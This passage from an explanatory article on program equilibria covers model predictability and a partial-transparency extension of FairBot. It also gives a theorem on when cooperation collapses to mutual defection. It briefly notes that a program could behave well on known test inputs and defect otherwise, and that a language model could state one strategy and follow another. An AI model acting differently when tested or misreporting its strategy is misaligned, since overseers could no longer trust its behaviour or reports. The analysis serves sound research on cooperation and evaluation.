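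An opponent who knew this could exploit it, but if the model's other moves follow the equilibrium, even the best response gains only about 0.06 chips per deal against the top models and 0.13 against the weakest. The loss could be greater in other games. For example, the ε-grounded FairBot would never finish a game against its copy if it always chose to simulate. A model can avoid the problem by writing a program that calls a random-number generator, but it can't be relied on to randomise when it chooses each action itself.

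Predictability makes similarity a more plausible cause of cooperation. If a model almost always gives the same answer to the same question, two copies of it in the same position will nearly always choose alike, even if neither has analysed the other. Two copies that both cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore have done so independently. Shadarevian and colleagues also found that models of similar strength agreed with each other more often than models from the same company did. One way to test whether a model is responding to the other program is to pair it with one that it can see will defect. If the model still cooperates, it is not acting on what it has read.

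### When a program sees only part of its opponent

In all the experiments where programs or documents respond to each other, each player sees exactly what will determine the other's action. People who deal with a deployed language model rarely see this. They may be able to ask it questions, or may know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues, who worked out many of the results about limited proofs, have extended the theory to such cases.

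In this model, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a list of possible opponents with a probability for each. A rule called a transparency map determines the belief from the program the opponent submits. At one extreme, the belief always gives probability 1 to the actual opponent, which brings back the original theory. At the other, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action, as in the ordinary game.

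Duclaux and colleagues adapt FairBot(k) to this setting. For each program on the list, the new version searches for a proof that the program would cooperate if it knew for certain whom it was facing. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total is at least α (0.8, for example), which they call the caution parameter.

Unlike the original FairBot, the adapted version is exploitable. Every program that passes its test would cooperate with an opponent that program could identify, but the actual opponent may not be one of those programs. If the adapted FairBot assigns an 80% probability to a defector being a cooperative program, it cooperates and gets the worst payoff.

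The main theorem in this part of the paper describes when partial information is useless. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive and any action, there is another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria, in which neither player picks a program at random, are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

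In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that both players defect. Duclaux and colleagues define the game only by the order of its payoffs, T > R > P > S, which is enough for the argument. T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector.

1. Suppose that two programs are in equilibrium and player 1's program cooperates.
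2. Since player 1 has undetectable deviations, there is a program that looks the same to player 2 but defects on the belief that player 1's program receives.
3. If player 1 submits this program instead, player 2's program receives the same belief as before and takes the same action.
4. Player 1 now defects, and defecting pays more whatever player 2 does. So the two programs were not in equilibrium after all.

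If player 2 knows only how player 1's program behaves on a fixed set of test inputs, player 1 can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and defects on any other. Tests can therefore support cooperation only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game.

Cooperation becomes possible once beliefs are informative enough about behaviour, and the change can be abrupt. Suppose there are ten possible programs, six of which pass the adapted FairBot's test. The belief gives a weight t to the actual opponent and spreads the rest evenly over all ten. Against one of the six, the total probability of the programs that pass is t + 0.6(1 − t). With a caution of 0.8, the adapted FairBot cooperates when t is at least 0.5 and defects when it is 0.49. Against one of the other four, the total is 0.6(1 − t), which never reaches 0.8, so the adapted FairBot always defects.

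In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, greater transparency increased how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much emerged in simulated populations where successful programs spread. They have not proved that it always does. More information helps a program detect a deviation, but it also changes the program's input and so may change its behaviour.

The players in these experiments are toy programs, a few lines long, and the researchers specify their beliefs. It is unclear how to measure a weight like t for two language models, so the 0.5 in the illustration doesn't indicate how much real systems would have to know about each other. The theorem on undetectable deviations is more general, because it doesn't depend on how the programs reason. It also points to an assumption behind the experiments with language models, that no player can show one strategy and follow another.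 The assumption holds there because Glass's judge carries out each document as written, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner run the programs that the players submit. It could fail for a language model that describes its strategy and then chooses its own action.
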